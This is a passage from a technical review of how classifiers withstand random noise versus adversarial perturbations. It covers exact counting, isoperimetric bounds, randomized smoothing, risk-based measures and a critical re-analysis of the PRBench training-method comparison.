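BDD4BNN, the program by Zhang and colleagues, counts exactly how many inputs within a chosen distance of x the network assigns to each class. It first builds a decision diagram of those inputs, then adds the network one layer at a time, keeping only the combinations of neuron outputs that those inputs can produce. This produces one diagram for each class, and counting the inputs in each diagram takes little extra time.

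The group tested eight networks with 64 to 784 inputs and at most 200 hidden neurons, using ten digit images and radii from 2 to 6. Within a limit of eight hours per case, the program finished all cases up to radius 4, 75 of 80 at radius 5 and 48 of 80 at radius 6. Running time seemed to depend more on the width of the layers than on the number of inputs. At radius 4, a network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons took about 11 minutes on average, while a network with 784 inputs took 7 seconds, probably because its first layer has only 30 neurons. At radius 6, the 784-input network took about four minutes for a neighbourhood of about 320 trillion images, too many to check one by one.

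These diagrams could also give nearly exact results for bit-flip noise, by weighting the inputs instead of counting them. With 784 pixels and p = 0.001, about 2 in 100,000 noisy copies have more than six flips, so the unexamined inputs could add at most 0.002 percentage points to q(x). At p = 0.01, two-thirds of the copies have more than six flips, so a radius of 6 is too small.

The program compares each prediction with the true class, so the reported shares can include ordinary errors as well as prediction changes. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, 36% of inputs within two flips counted as adversarial, averaged over the ten images. But the network had misclassified four of the ten images before any flips, so much of that figure probably reflects these errors.

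Zhang's group also used the exact counts to check NPAQ's estimates, which were within the tolerance in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%. The group notes that this is below the guaranteed 80%, but a method that was right exactly 80% of the time would get 89 or fewer of 115 cases right more than a quarter of the time. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ.

The 26 estimates that were wrong by a factor of more than 1.8 are more surprising, because the counts changed so little in NPAQ's own test of ε. The two programs may not have counted the same thing. At least one of the exact figures also looks wrong. The paper gives an average adversarial share of 97% for one network at radius 4, but its table of safe distances implies a share of at most 3% for four of the ten images. Nine of the 115 comparisons come from that network and radius, so the total of 89 may be slightly off.

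### Certified counts

A bug in a counting program can produce a wrong but plausible number. Yang's group addresses this with a counter that also outputs a certificate, which records the number of parity conditions and the solutions that remained. A separate, formally verified checker confirms those solutions, then has the SAT solver produce a proof that there are no others and verifies that proof. While developing the system, the group discovered a bug in their own solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

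Their solver also treats each neuron as a single condition, whereas earlier programs translated neurons into standard logical clauses, which can produce millions of variables for a few hundred neurons. On the 960 robustness questions from the NPAQ paper, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for counting and for checking, the new system produced 827 fully certified counts. The previous certified method produced 41 and took 218 times as long, on average, on the questions that both completed.

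The certificate confirms that the program ran correctly, but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is close to the true count. Yang's group used the same settings as NPAQ, so a certified count can still be wrong by a factor of 1.8, with up to a 20% chance of a larger error. The 960 questions also cover the same small networks and distances of two to five flips. In 600 of these questions, the neighbourhood contains only 5,051 images.

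### How large a model can be

Yang's group describes the binarised networks that earlier counting methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, but the group's own tests use networks no larger than that. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million weights, roughly 500 times as many as NPAQ's largest model, and its weights are not limited to +1 and −1. *QVIP* (2022), which verifies networks whose weights have several bits, concludes that decision-diagram methods "can hardly be extended" to them.

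Exact counting is practical for decision trees, linear models with rounded weights and very small binarised networks. Many classifiers for medical or financial records with yes/no features are decision trees or linear models with rounded weights. For larger networks, random sampling is still the practical choice.

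## What the flip probability implies about the worst case

The methods described so far measure how often random noise changes a prediction. Many assessors also worry about attackers. The flip probability gives some information about how vulnerable a prediction is to attack, but how much depends mainly on the shape of the decision boundary around x.

### What follows by logic

If the noise always keeps the input inside the neighbourhood and q(x) is above zero, the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example. One changed prediction in a random sample proves this, because the perturbed input that caused it is an adversarial example. Its distance from x is also an upper limit on r(x). Gaussian and bit-flip noise can move an input any distance, so the assessor must then check that the perturbed input lies inside the neighbourhood.

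A positive flip probability estimated by a formula doesn't prove that there is an adversarial example near the input. The Taylor and MMSE formulas of Han's group, for instance, give a positive estimate for every input.

A flip probability near zero doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because they may occupy little or no volume. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a ball of adversarial examples with a tenth of the radius of a ball-shaped neighbourhood fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume, and random sampling would never hit it in practice.

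Binary inputs are an exception, because each of them has a positive probability under bit-flip noise. An input at distance d from x has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and closer inputs are more likely if p is below ½. So if an exact count or a sound upper bound puts q(x) below this value, no input within distance d can be in another class. With 100 features and p = 0.1, r(x) must be more than 2 if the flip probability is below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Running the classifier on all 5,050 other inputs within two flips would show for certain whether r(x) is more than 2, whereas sampling would take about 9 million draws without a change to support that claim with 95% confidence.

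### One distance, many flip probabilities

Knowing r(x) leaves q(x) almost undetermined. Suppose x has 100 binary features, each feature flips with probability 0.1, and the nearest adversarial example is two flips away. Then q(x) depends on how many other inputs the classifier assigns to a different class from x.

| Inputs in the other class | Calculation | q(x) |
|---|---|---|
| One input at distance 2 and no other | 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
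| Every input in which two specific features are both reversed | 0.1² | 0.01 |
| Every input with at least two flips | 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ | 0.9997 |

For any classifier, the flip probability q(x) is at least the probability that the noise produces one particular input at distance r(x), and at most the probability that the noise flips r(x) or more features. When r(x) = 2, q(x) is between 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.9997.

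The upper limit also gives a weak bound on r(x) from q(x). The noise flips 18 or more of the 100 features only 1.0% of the time, so if r(x) were 18 or more, q(x) could not exceed 1.0%. A q(x) of 2% therefore proves that an adversarial example exists within 17 flips. This bound is little help against an attacker, since the noise flips 10 features on average.

Changing a classifier can even move the two measures in opposite directions. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, make linear neurons with binary inputs harder to attack by replacing each weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign. They prove that this never reduces the average distance to the boundary over all possible inputs. But suppose a neuron has 10,001 inputs, one of which has such a large weight that it always decides the output. The replacement turns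 this dictator function into a majority vote, which, as in the earlier comparison, is harder to attack but about six times as sensitive to noise at a rate of 1%. (The method selects neurons for which the replacement costs little accuracy, so it would probably leave this one alone.)

### Why random noise has to be so much longer

The two measures agree best when the boundary is flat. As with linear models, q(x) under Gaussian noise is then Φ(−r(x)/σ), so the assessor can calculate the distance from the flip probability:

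r(x) = −σΦ⁻¹(q(x)).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate under noise. The nearest error is then 0.23 from x, regardless of the number of features. With three features, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.17, which is shorter than that distance. With the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, its length is 5.54, or 24 times that distance.

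Random noise spreads its length over all directions, and only the part that points towards the boundary can change the prediction. In n dimensions that part is typically 1/√n of the noise's length. To reach the boundary, noise therefore typically has to be about √n times as long as the worst perturbation, or 55 times for 3,072 features. At that length, σ equals r(x) and the prediction changes 16% of the time. Noise 24 times as long as r(x) changes it 1% of the time, and noise 12 times as long changes it about twice in a million draws.

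In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues compared the size of the random noise a linear classifier can withstand with the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. They proved that the ratio of the first to the second grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of features. For 3,072 features and noise that changes at most 1% of predictions, their bounds put the ratio between 17 and 38.

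They also trained support vector machines, a classic type of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. The flat-boundary formula predicts a ratio of 12 for these 784-pixel images. The linear model matched that prediction, and models with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10. Each image had a length of 1 as a vector of pixel values. For the linear model, noise of length 0.97 changed only 1% of predictions on average, while an adversarial perturbation needed a length of only 0.08.

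The same factor explains the early result of Szegedy's group, in which adversarial changes of 0.058 per pixel always caused errors and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 never did. Over 784 pixels, the adversarial changes have a length of about 1.6. If the boundary is flat and 1.6 away, the noise would have to push the image 16 standard deviations toward the boundary to cause an error.

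Random noise is also a poor way to find close adversarial examples. In the example with σ = 0.1, a noisy copy that changes the prediction is about 5.5 from x. The assessor can move it straight back towards x and stop just before the original prediction returns, but the result is typically still about 4.8 from x, which is about 20 times as far away as the nearest adversarial example.

### How flat real boundaries are

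The 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues extends the theory to curved boundaries and to attackers who can search only part of the input space. If an attacker is limited to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) times r(x). When m is 1% of n, that is only 10 times as long as the perturbation an unrestricted attacker needs, so searching even a small subspace is far more dangerous than adding random noise.

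The proof requires the boundary to curve gently, with a radius of curvature at least 5n/m times r(x). For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 15,000 times r(x). This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In tests on four combinations of network and dataset, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation was within 10% of the prediction. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 34% in the least regular case. The tests did not include single random directions, for which the proof requires the flattest boundary.

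For each image, Ford and colleagues found the level of Gaussian noise at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. They counted errors against the true label, so an error is the same as a changed prediction when the model classifies the original image correctly. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the nearest error found was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

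The formula can still be badly wrong for a single image. One network labelled a panda photograph as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. From this, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" image is 0.246 away, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to target any class found an error only 0.024 away. Someone who saw only the poodle errors would have overestimated the minimum flip distance tenfold.

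Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check claims about defences against attacks. They tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they made the gradient useless to the attacks of the time, and none reduced errors under Gaussian noise. A large reported gain against attackers is therefore suspect if the defence leaves q(x) unchanged. The check is not conclusive, because Ford and colleagues also found an adversarially trained digit network that had become more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

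### The isoperimetric argument

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality relates noise errors to distances without assuming a flat boundary. If a region contains a share q of the noisy copies of x, with q below ½, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of that region. Exactly half do when the region's boundary is flat, so no other shape with the same q is farther from the typical noisy copy.

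With noise of σ = 0.1 and a flip probability of q = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an input that changes the prediction. For the typical noisy copy to be 0.5 away from such an input, the flip probability would have to be below 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that the five models they tested were already close to this limit on distance. Making noisy images much harder to attack would therefore require these models to make far fewer errors under noise.

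This result applies to the noisy copies of x, and x itself can be much farther from the boundary. Suppose the boundary around a CIFAR-10 image x is a sphere of radius 5.71 centred on x. With σ = 0.1, the noise has an average length of 5.54 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of draws cross the sphere and change the prediction. A typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the boundary, as the inequality requires. But x is 5.71 away, more than 24 times as far as it would be from a flat boundary with the same flip probability.

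No boundary with a flip probability of 1% can be further from x than this sphere, so r(x) is at most 5.71. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, the flip probability sets no lower limit on r(x), because the boundary could have a thin spike that almost touches x.

Other isoperimetric results replace the noisy copies of one input with a distribution of data. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers inputs spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The error rate alone then sets an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error, which is reached when all the errors lie in one round cap. Three trained networks came close to that limit. The limit also applies to an average, so a particular input can be much further from an error.

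A low error rate doesn't guarantee large distances either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses results that apply even to classifiers with no errors on ordinary test data. In those cases, adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the problem, for instance when the classes lie close together.

### Isoperimetry on binary inputs

Similar results hold for Hamming distance. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider images made of N values and any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For any c > 0, the fraction of images in that class that keep their class under every change to at most 2 + c√N values is less than 2e^(−2c²).

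For black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, this means more than 95% of the images in such a class can change class within 23 flips. With a million pixels, the limit is about 1,360 flips, or 0.14% of the pixels. Dai and Gifford also show that a simple rule, which compares the sum of all the values with a threshold, needs on the order of √N changes, as in the limit above. No theorem that covers every classifier could therefore give a much smaller limit.

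Like the earlier result of Diochnos's group, this one gives every possible input the same weight, so it may not hold for real images. Dai and Gifford point out that a person who labels images is also a classifier, so some of these small changes must alter the label a person gives. A change of class within 23 flips is therefore not always a mistake.

Giving all inputs equal weight is the same as applying bit-flip noise with p = ½, which removes all information about x. At lower noise rates, a boundary centred on x again shows why the results for typical inputs needn't hold for x. Suppose a classifier changes its prediction exactly when at least 18 of x's 100 features are flipped. At p = 0.1, the flip probability is 1.0%. A typical noisy copy already has 10 flips, so it needs eight more to change class, while x needs 18.

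### Smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, predicts most often for noisy copies of the input. For the smoothed classifier, a probability under noise does give a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the base classifier returns the most common class with probability p_A. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* quotes the standard result from a 2019 paper by Cohen and co-authors: the smoothed prediction can't change at any distance below

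R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is called the two-class bound because it allows all the remaining probability to belong to a single rival class. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.58.

The guarantee holds because moving x also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Of all the regions that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. After a move of length d, the original class therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above ½ when d < R. In the example, the original class still has a probability of at least 91% after a move of 0.25.

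R has the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary. For an ordinary classifier, this formula gives the correct distance only if the boundary is flat. But R is a valid guarantee for the smoothed classifier whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

If the base classifier's prediction for x is also the most common one, p_A equals 1 − q(x), and a single measurement gives both the flip probability and R. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have an adversarial example very close to x, in a region too small to affect the vote. Getting the guarantee requires deploying the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier many times for each prediction.

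In practice, p_A must be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same prediction, the 95% lower limit on p_A is 0.9997, which gives a radius of 3.4σ. A million matching predictions raise the radius only to 4.5σ.

The √n factor also means that the base classifier must cope with noise much longer than the guaranteed radius. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 13.9, which is 24 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58. More noise increases R only if p_A doesn't fall too far, and it may also make the smoothed classifier less accurate. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* reduces this problem for models with many outputs, such as those that label every pixel, by adding less noise to the parts of the image that matter most for each output.

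### Smoothing with bit flips

Bit-flip noise gives a similar guarantee in Hamming distance. Suppose the noise flips each feature with probability p = 0.1, and the base classifier assigns 99% of the noisy copies of x to one class. If an attacker reverses one feature of x, that feature has its reversed value in a noisy copy with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, so no noisy copy becomes more than 9 times as likely as before. The other classes had a total probability of 1% and now have at most 9%. The original class keeps at least 91%, so the smoothed prediction stays the same.

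If the attacker flips two features, some noisy copies become 9² = 81 times as likely. The other classes could then have a combined probability of 81%, leaving 19% for the original class, so the guarantee covers exactly one flip.

One of the classifiers in the earlier table reaches this limit. It changes its prediction whenever two specific features are both reversed, so its flip probability is 1%. If an attacker reverses those two features, the classifier assigns 81% of the noisy copies of the resulting input to the other class.

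To guarantee that two flips won't change the prediction, the share of the original input's noisy copies assigned to other classes must be below 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. For three flips, it must be below 0.07%. Each additional flip, up to six, divides the allowed share by nine, regardless of the number of features.

In the five-feature example, 95.3% of the noisy copies of 11110 are in class 1. After any single flip of the input, at least 57% must still be in class 1, so the smoothed prediction cannot change. The true minimum for this classifier is 77.5%. The guaranteed figure is lower because it has to hold for every base classifier with the same 95.3%.

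Bojchevski's group proposed sparsity-aware versions, which use separate rates for removing and adding 1s. For the earlier patient with 10 of 1,000 diagnosis codes, suppose the rates are 0.1 for removals and 0.001 for additions, and p_A is again 0.99. If an attacker deletes a code, no noisy record becomes more than 10 times as likely, so the original class keeps a probability of at least 90%. If the attacker adds a code, noisy records with that code become 900 times as likely, and the combined probability of the other classes could reach 90%.

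The guarantee thus covers one deletion but no additions. Noise that almost never adds a code provides little information about how the base classifier treats records with extra codes. A report on such a classifier should state separate limits for additions and deletions.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some measures give bad perturbations more weight than an average does, without depending entirely on the worst one. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness does this by searching for an unfavourable noise distribution. The measures below keep the noise distribution fixed and summarise the model's loss in different ways.

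Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a norm of the loss:

(E[lossˢ])^(1/s), averaged over the noise.

With s = 1, the norm is the average loss. As s increases, the largest losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the norm approaches the maximum. The paper calls the exponent q, which is unrelated to the flip probability. The norm is also useful with Gaussian noise, where the maximum is meaningless because the noise can move the input any distance.

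When the exponent s is large, the result is hard to estimate by simple random sampling because it depends on rare perturbations with very high losses. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with a probability that increases with the loss, gradually strengthen this preference, and take the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinary digit network and s = 100, their estimate was 1.42, while 2,000 simple random draws gave 0.25 and an attack found an average loss of 11.6.

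Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that the exponent has no clear meaning for robustness and that the norm is too slow to calculate during training. They instead choose a share ρ of perturbations to ignore and use the ρ-essential supremum, which is the smallest value that the loss exceeds for at most that share. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this supremum is 0 if the error probability is at most ρ and 1 if it is higher. Its average over a dataset is the share of inputs whose error probability exceeds ρ.

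This measure is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues train with an upper bound borrowed from finance, the conditional value-at-risk. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, and for a continuous distribution of losses it equals

the minimum over α of α + E[max(loss − α, 0)]/ρ.

Finding the best α is a convex problem, so gradient steps on randomly drawn perturbations can solve it. When ρ = 1, the result is the average loss. As ρ approaches zero, the result approaches the largest loss, ignoring any set of perturbations with total probability zero.

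The table compares these measures for two inputs to a two-class classifier. Both have a loss of 0.1 for most perturbations. Input A has a loss of 10 for the worst 0.1%, and input B has a loss of 1 for the worst 5%. With the usual logarithmic loss, any value above 0.69 means the prediction is wrong, so the error probabilities are 0.1% for A and 5% for B.

| Measure | Input A | Input B | What it ignores |
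|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.11 | 0.15 | Almost all of the effect of rare failures |
| Norm with s = 10 | 5.0 | 0.74 | Most of the difference between rare and common failures |
| ρ-essential supremum, ρ = 1% | 0.1 | 1 | The worst 1% of perturbations, however bad they are |
| Conditional value-at-risk, ρ = 1% | 1.09 | 1 | The other 99% of perturbations |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | How likely the worst perturbation is |

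Input A is safer by average loss and the ρ-essential supremum, while input B is safer by the other three measures. The right choice depends on whether a very confident error does more harm than a marginal one.

If only the predicted class matters, these measures give no information beyond the error probability q of a single input. The norm is q^(1/s), the ρ-essential supremum is 1 if q is above ρ and 0 otherwise, and the conditional value-at-risk is the smaller of q/ρ and 1. At ρ = ½, the ρ-essential supremum is the median loss, not the average loss as Robey and colleagues claim for symmetric noise. If 10% of perturbations cause errors, the median is 0 and the average is 0.1.

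When inputs have many features, letting a classifier fail on even a tiny share of perturbations removes most of the protection against attackers. Robey and colleagues analyse a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. To withstand every perturbation, the classifier must keep its boundary a distance ε from the input. With 3,072 features, that distance falls to about 0.04ε if the classifier may fail on the worst 1% of perturbations, and to about 0.09ε if it may fail on only one in a million.

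Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage because, for any fixed ρ above zero, the loss of accuracy disappears as the number of features grows. That is reasonable for random disturbances, but it does not help against an attacker who can find the ignored perturbations. With their CIFAR-10 network, 88.55% of test images met the 1% limit, but only 0.71% withstood an attack.

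## Scoring whole models on both measures

The two figures just given for Robey's CIFAR-10 network, one under noise and one under attack, each combine results for thousands of images into one score for the whole model. The method of combining them can determine which of two models looks better.

### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the average, over all test inputs, of the estimated probability that the prediction is unchanged (or correct). Zhao formally defines this score as the expected value of 1 − q(x) over the distribution of inputs and calls it "total statistical robustness".

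A threshold score is the share of inputs whose probability of being classified correctly after a random perturbation is at least 1 − ρ. Robey and colleagues proposed it together with their training method. With ρ = 0.01, an input counts toward the score if at most 1% of perturbations cause an error.

An attack score is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has searched the neighbourhood for errors. A better attack might find more errors, so the attack score is an upper limit on worst-case robustness. An input with no errors in its neighbourhood passes any threshold, so a model's worst-case robustness can't exceed its threshold score if both use the same inputs, neighbourhood and reference label.

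A mean of 95% could come from a model that fails on 5% of perturbations for every input, or from one that never fails on 95% of inputs and always fails on the rest. At ρ = 0.01, the first model's threshold score is 0% and the second's is 95%. This matters because an operator can send the second model's few fragile inputs to a human, but can't send every input. A mean also hides differences between classes, such as those between frogs and aeroplanes in Han's experiment.

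### The PRBench comparison

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using all three kinds of score. Its benchmark, PRBench, first appeared in November 2025 and covers 222 trained models on seven image datasets.

The methods differ in the images they train on. Standard training uses the original images. Noise training adds one random perturbation to each image, and value-at-risk training draws 20 and concentrates on those with the highest losses. PGD training, the usual form of adversarial training, follows the gradient for ten steps to find a damaging perturbation and trains on the result. KL-PGD, a variant the group added, searches instead for the perturbation that most changes the predicted class probabilities. AT-PR is a hybrid that uses attacks but is designed to improve the probability measure. For PGD training, the group limited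 each pixel change to 8/255, or about 0.03, on every dataset except the handwritten digits.

The table gives the published results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The four probabilistic robustness columns show means under uniform noise at the stated radius, estimated from 100 random perturbations per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under AutoAttack | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
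|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 82.32% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Value-at-risk | 89.91% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 78.62% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 97.86% | 96.54% | 94.72% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 97.01% | 95.46% | 160 |

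The threshold scores show that errors can be spread unevenly across images. At radius 0.03, the standard network has a mean of 97.64%, but 5% of the images in that average fail on more than a tenth of their perturbations. The scores at ρ = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 imply that these images account for at least 47% of all the errors.

A hundred draws per image are too few to apply the strictest threshold, ρ = 0.01, reliably. An image with a true error probability of 2% should fail, but it has a 40% chance of producing at most one error in 100 draws and therefore passing.

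In the published results, adversarial training does best at every radius, with or without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at that measure.

### Counting all the images

In that table, clean accuracy and the attack score cover the whole test set, but the probabilistic scores cover only the images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. PGD training's 99.63% therefore excludes the 16% of images that the network misclassifies without perturbation, while standard training's 97.64% excludes only 5%.

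Multiplying each probabilistic score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the perturbation, averaged over the noise. The next table, which does not appear in the paper, shows these products. It adds a network trained on Gaussian noise, which has a clean accuracy of 93.32%.

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
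| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Value-at-risk | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

At radius 0.03, standard training now beats PGD training by 9 points. At 0.12 the order reverses, and PGD training leads by 35 points.

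The recalculated figures are slightly too low because they don't count cases where noise corrects a wrong prediction. This can't explain the result at 0.03. For the PGD network to match standard training, noise would have to correct more than half of its initial errors, but its predictions hardly ever change at that radius.

The group leaves out misclassified images because a model can be "robustly wrong", giving the same wrong answer for every perturbed copy. They also report that Robey's code includes such images in the threshold score, which they treat as an error and correct.

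The reason is sound if the reference label is the model's own prediction. But PRBench uses the true label, so a robustly wrong image already scores 0. One of the papers the group quotes in support also says that the robustness of a misclassified sample "should be 0". The multiplication gives these images a score of 0, whereas leaving them out favours models that make more mistakes on clean images.

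The published score is useful to someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know how often noise makes a correct prediction wrong, because the model's initial errors are irrelevant to that question. Comparisons between models should also report a score that covers every image.

### The gaps between training and test images

PRBench also reports generalisation gaps, meaning the score on the training images minus that on the test images. At radius 0.03, the gap in probabilistic robustness is 6.2 points for standard training, 4.8 for uniform noise, 3.9 for value-at-risk, 11.4 for PGD and 11.7 for AT-PR.

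These gaps seem to be calculated over all images, unlike the scores printed beside them. Adding the 11.4-point gap for PGD training to its published test score of 99.63% would give an impossible training score of 111%. Adding it to the recalculated test score of 83.5% gives a plausible 94.9%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the smaller gaps of noise-based methods with a stability argument. Their bound on the gap for adversarial training contains an extra term, which arises because the worst perturbation can jump from one place to another when the model's weights change slightly. An average over random perturbations has no such jumps. The bounds fit the general pattern, but the paper's statement that all noise-based methods have smaller gaps than adversarial training goes too far. One adversarial method, which also penalises differences between the outputs for the clean and the perturbed image,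 has a gap of 5.3 points, compared with 5.7 for training on Gaussian noise. (Its clean accuracy is only 73.98%.)

A small gap between training and test accuracy isn't a merit in itself. The standard network has no gap under attack because it gets every image wrong in both sets. The PGD-trained network has a gap of 25 points under a 20-step attack, so measuring its robustness on training images would greatly overstate it.

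### Whether the robustness is free

The claim holds for someone who needs protection from attackers anyway. Adversarial training also gives high stability under noise, whereas networks trained on random noise have an AutoAttack score of zero. The flat-boundary formula from the previous section explains why adversarial training has this effect: moving the boundary away from x in the worst direction also protects against random noise many times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

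PGD training has large drawbacks for a user who faces only chance disturbances. It lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and takes ten times as long as standard training, or about 50 minutes instead of 5 for the 100 epochs. If training on Gaussian noise takes as long as training on uniform noise, it takes about as long as standard training. In the recalculation, Gaussian noise training beats PGD training by 9 points at radius 0.03, by 8 at 0.08 and by 5 at 0.10, and the two are level at 0.12. KL-PGD does better than PGD and leads at 0.12, but it is behind Gaussian noise training at the three smaller radii.

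The larger radii also put noise training at a disadvantage. A radius of 0.12 is about four times the PGD training limit, and the group constrained its training noise to a norm ball as well. A user who expected noise of that strength could train on it, which the published comparison does not test. (Scores under deliberately unfavourable noise depend on the radius as well. For one CIFAR-10 network, the non-parametric estimate by Wang, Zhang and colleagues fell from 96.75% at 4/255 to 52.49% at 32/255.)

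The case for adversarial training is even weaker for vision transformers, which PRBench fine-tuned from pre-trained models. The largest, ViT-Large, has a clean accuracy of 98.46% after standard training and 87.85% after PGD training. Even at radius 0.12, the recalculated scores are 86.7% for standard training, 85.6% for PGD and 89.1% for uniform noise. An epoch takes 82 seconds with standard or noise training and 950 seconds with PGD. Noise training scores higher than PGD in 19 of the 20 comparisons across the five transformers and four radii. The exception is the smallest transformer at 0.12, where PGD leads by 0.4 points.

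PRBench also combines seven measures into one composite score, and adversarial training scores highest when all seven have equal weight. Two of the seven are probabilistic scores that leave out initial errors, and two measure performance under attack. Equal weights make little sense for a user who faces no attackers, and PRBench itself notes that priorities vary between applications.

### Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise

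The benchmark repeats some tests with Gaussian noise and with Laplace noise, which produces more small values and more large ones than Gaussian noise of the same variance. At a nominal radius of 0.12, the standard network's published score is 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.60% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. The PGD-trained network's scores, in the same order, are 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29%.

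Most of this difference seems to come from the strength of the noise, not its shape. Gaussian noise at 0.08 gives almost the same score as uniform noise at 0.10 for every network:

| Training | Gaussian noise, 0.08 | Uniform noise, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.88% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise | 82.46% | 82.32% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.23% | 92.14% |
| PGD | 96.68% | 96.59% |

One would expect this if the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the nominal radius and the program clips it at that radius. Such noise is typically 1.24 times as long as uniform noise of the same radius, and 0.10 is 1.25 times 0.08. The same factor would help explain why training on Gaussian noise worked better than training on uniform noise, since the network saw stronger perturbations. The benchmark's finding that PGD training is stable across noise distributions is therefore mainly about noise strength.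 All three distributions treat every pixel independently, so the results may not carry over to blur or a change of lighting.

### Training methods aimed at the probability

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-PR. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, while AT-PR looks for the widest region of errors, on the theory that removing it will remove the most adversarial examples. Zhao states the goal as finding the perturbation δ that maximises k, where every input within distance k of x + δ is an adversarial example. In practice, the program attacks each image from several random starting points, searches for the decision boundary near each adversarial example it finds, and trains on the example farthest from the boundary.

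The idea is intuitive in two dimensions but less convincing in 3,072, where even a ball with half the neighbourhood's radius holds practically none of the neighbourhood's volume. The width of the widest ball is therefore a poor guide to how often random noise causes an error, though it may still be a good way to choose varied training examples.

In tests on 38 models, Zhang and colleagues found that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than worst-case methods did, performed more evenly across inputs and had a smaller trade-off in generalisation. PRBench also gives AT-PR the highest probabilistic robustness in its CIFAR-10 table, but its lead over PGD is small, at 0.05 points for radius 0.03 and 0.6 for radius 0.12. The table has one figure per method and no range over repeated training runs, so the 0.05-point difference is not evidence that AT-PR is better. AT-PR's generalisation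 gap was no smaller than PGD's. Its more useful advantage was clean accuracy, 2.5 points above PGD's, although KL-PGD had higher clean accuracy still and took a sixth of the time.

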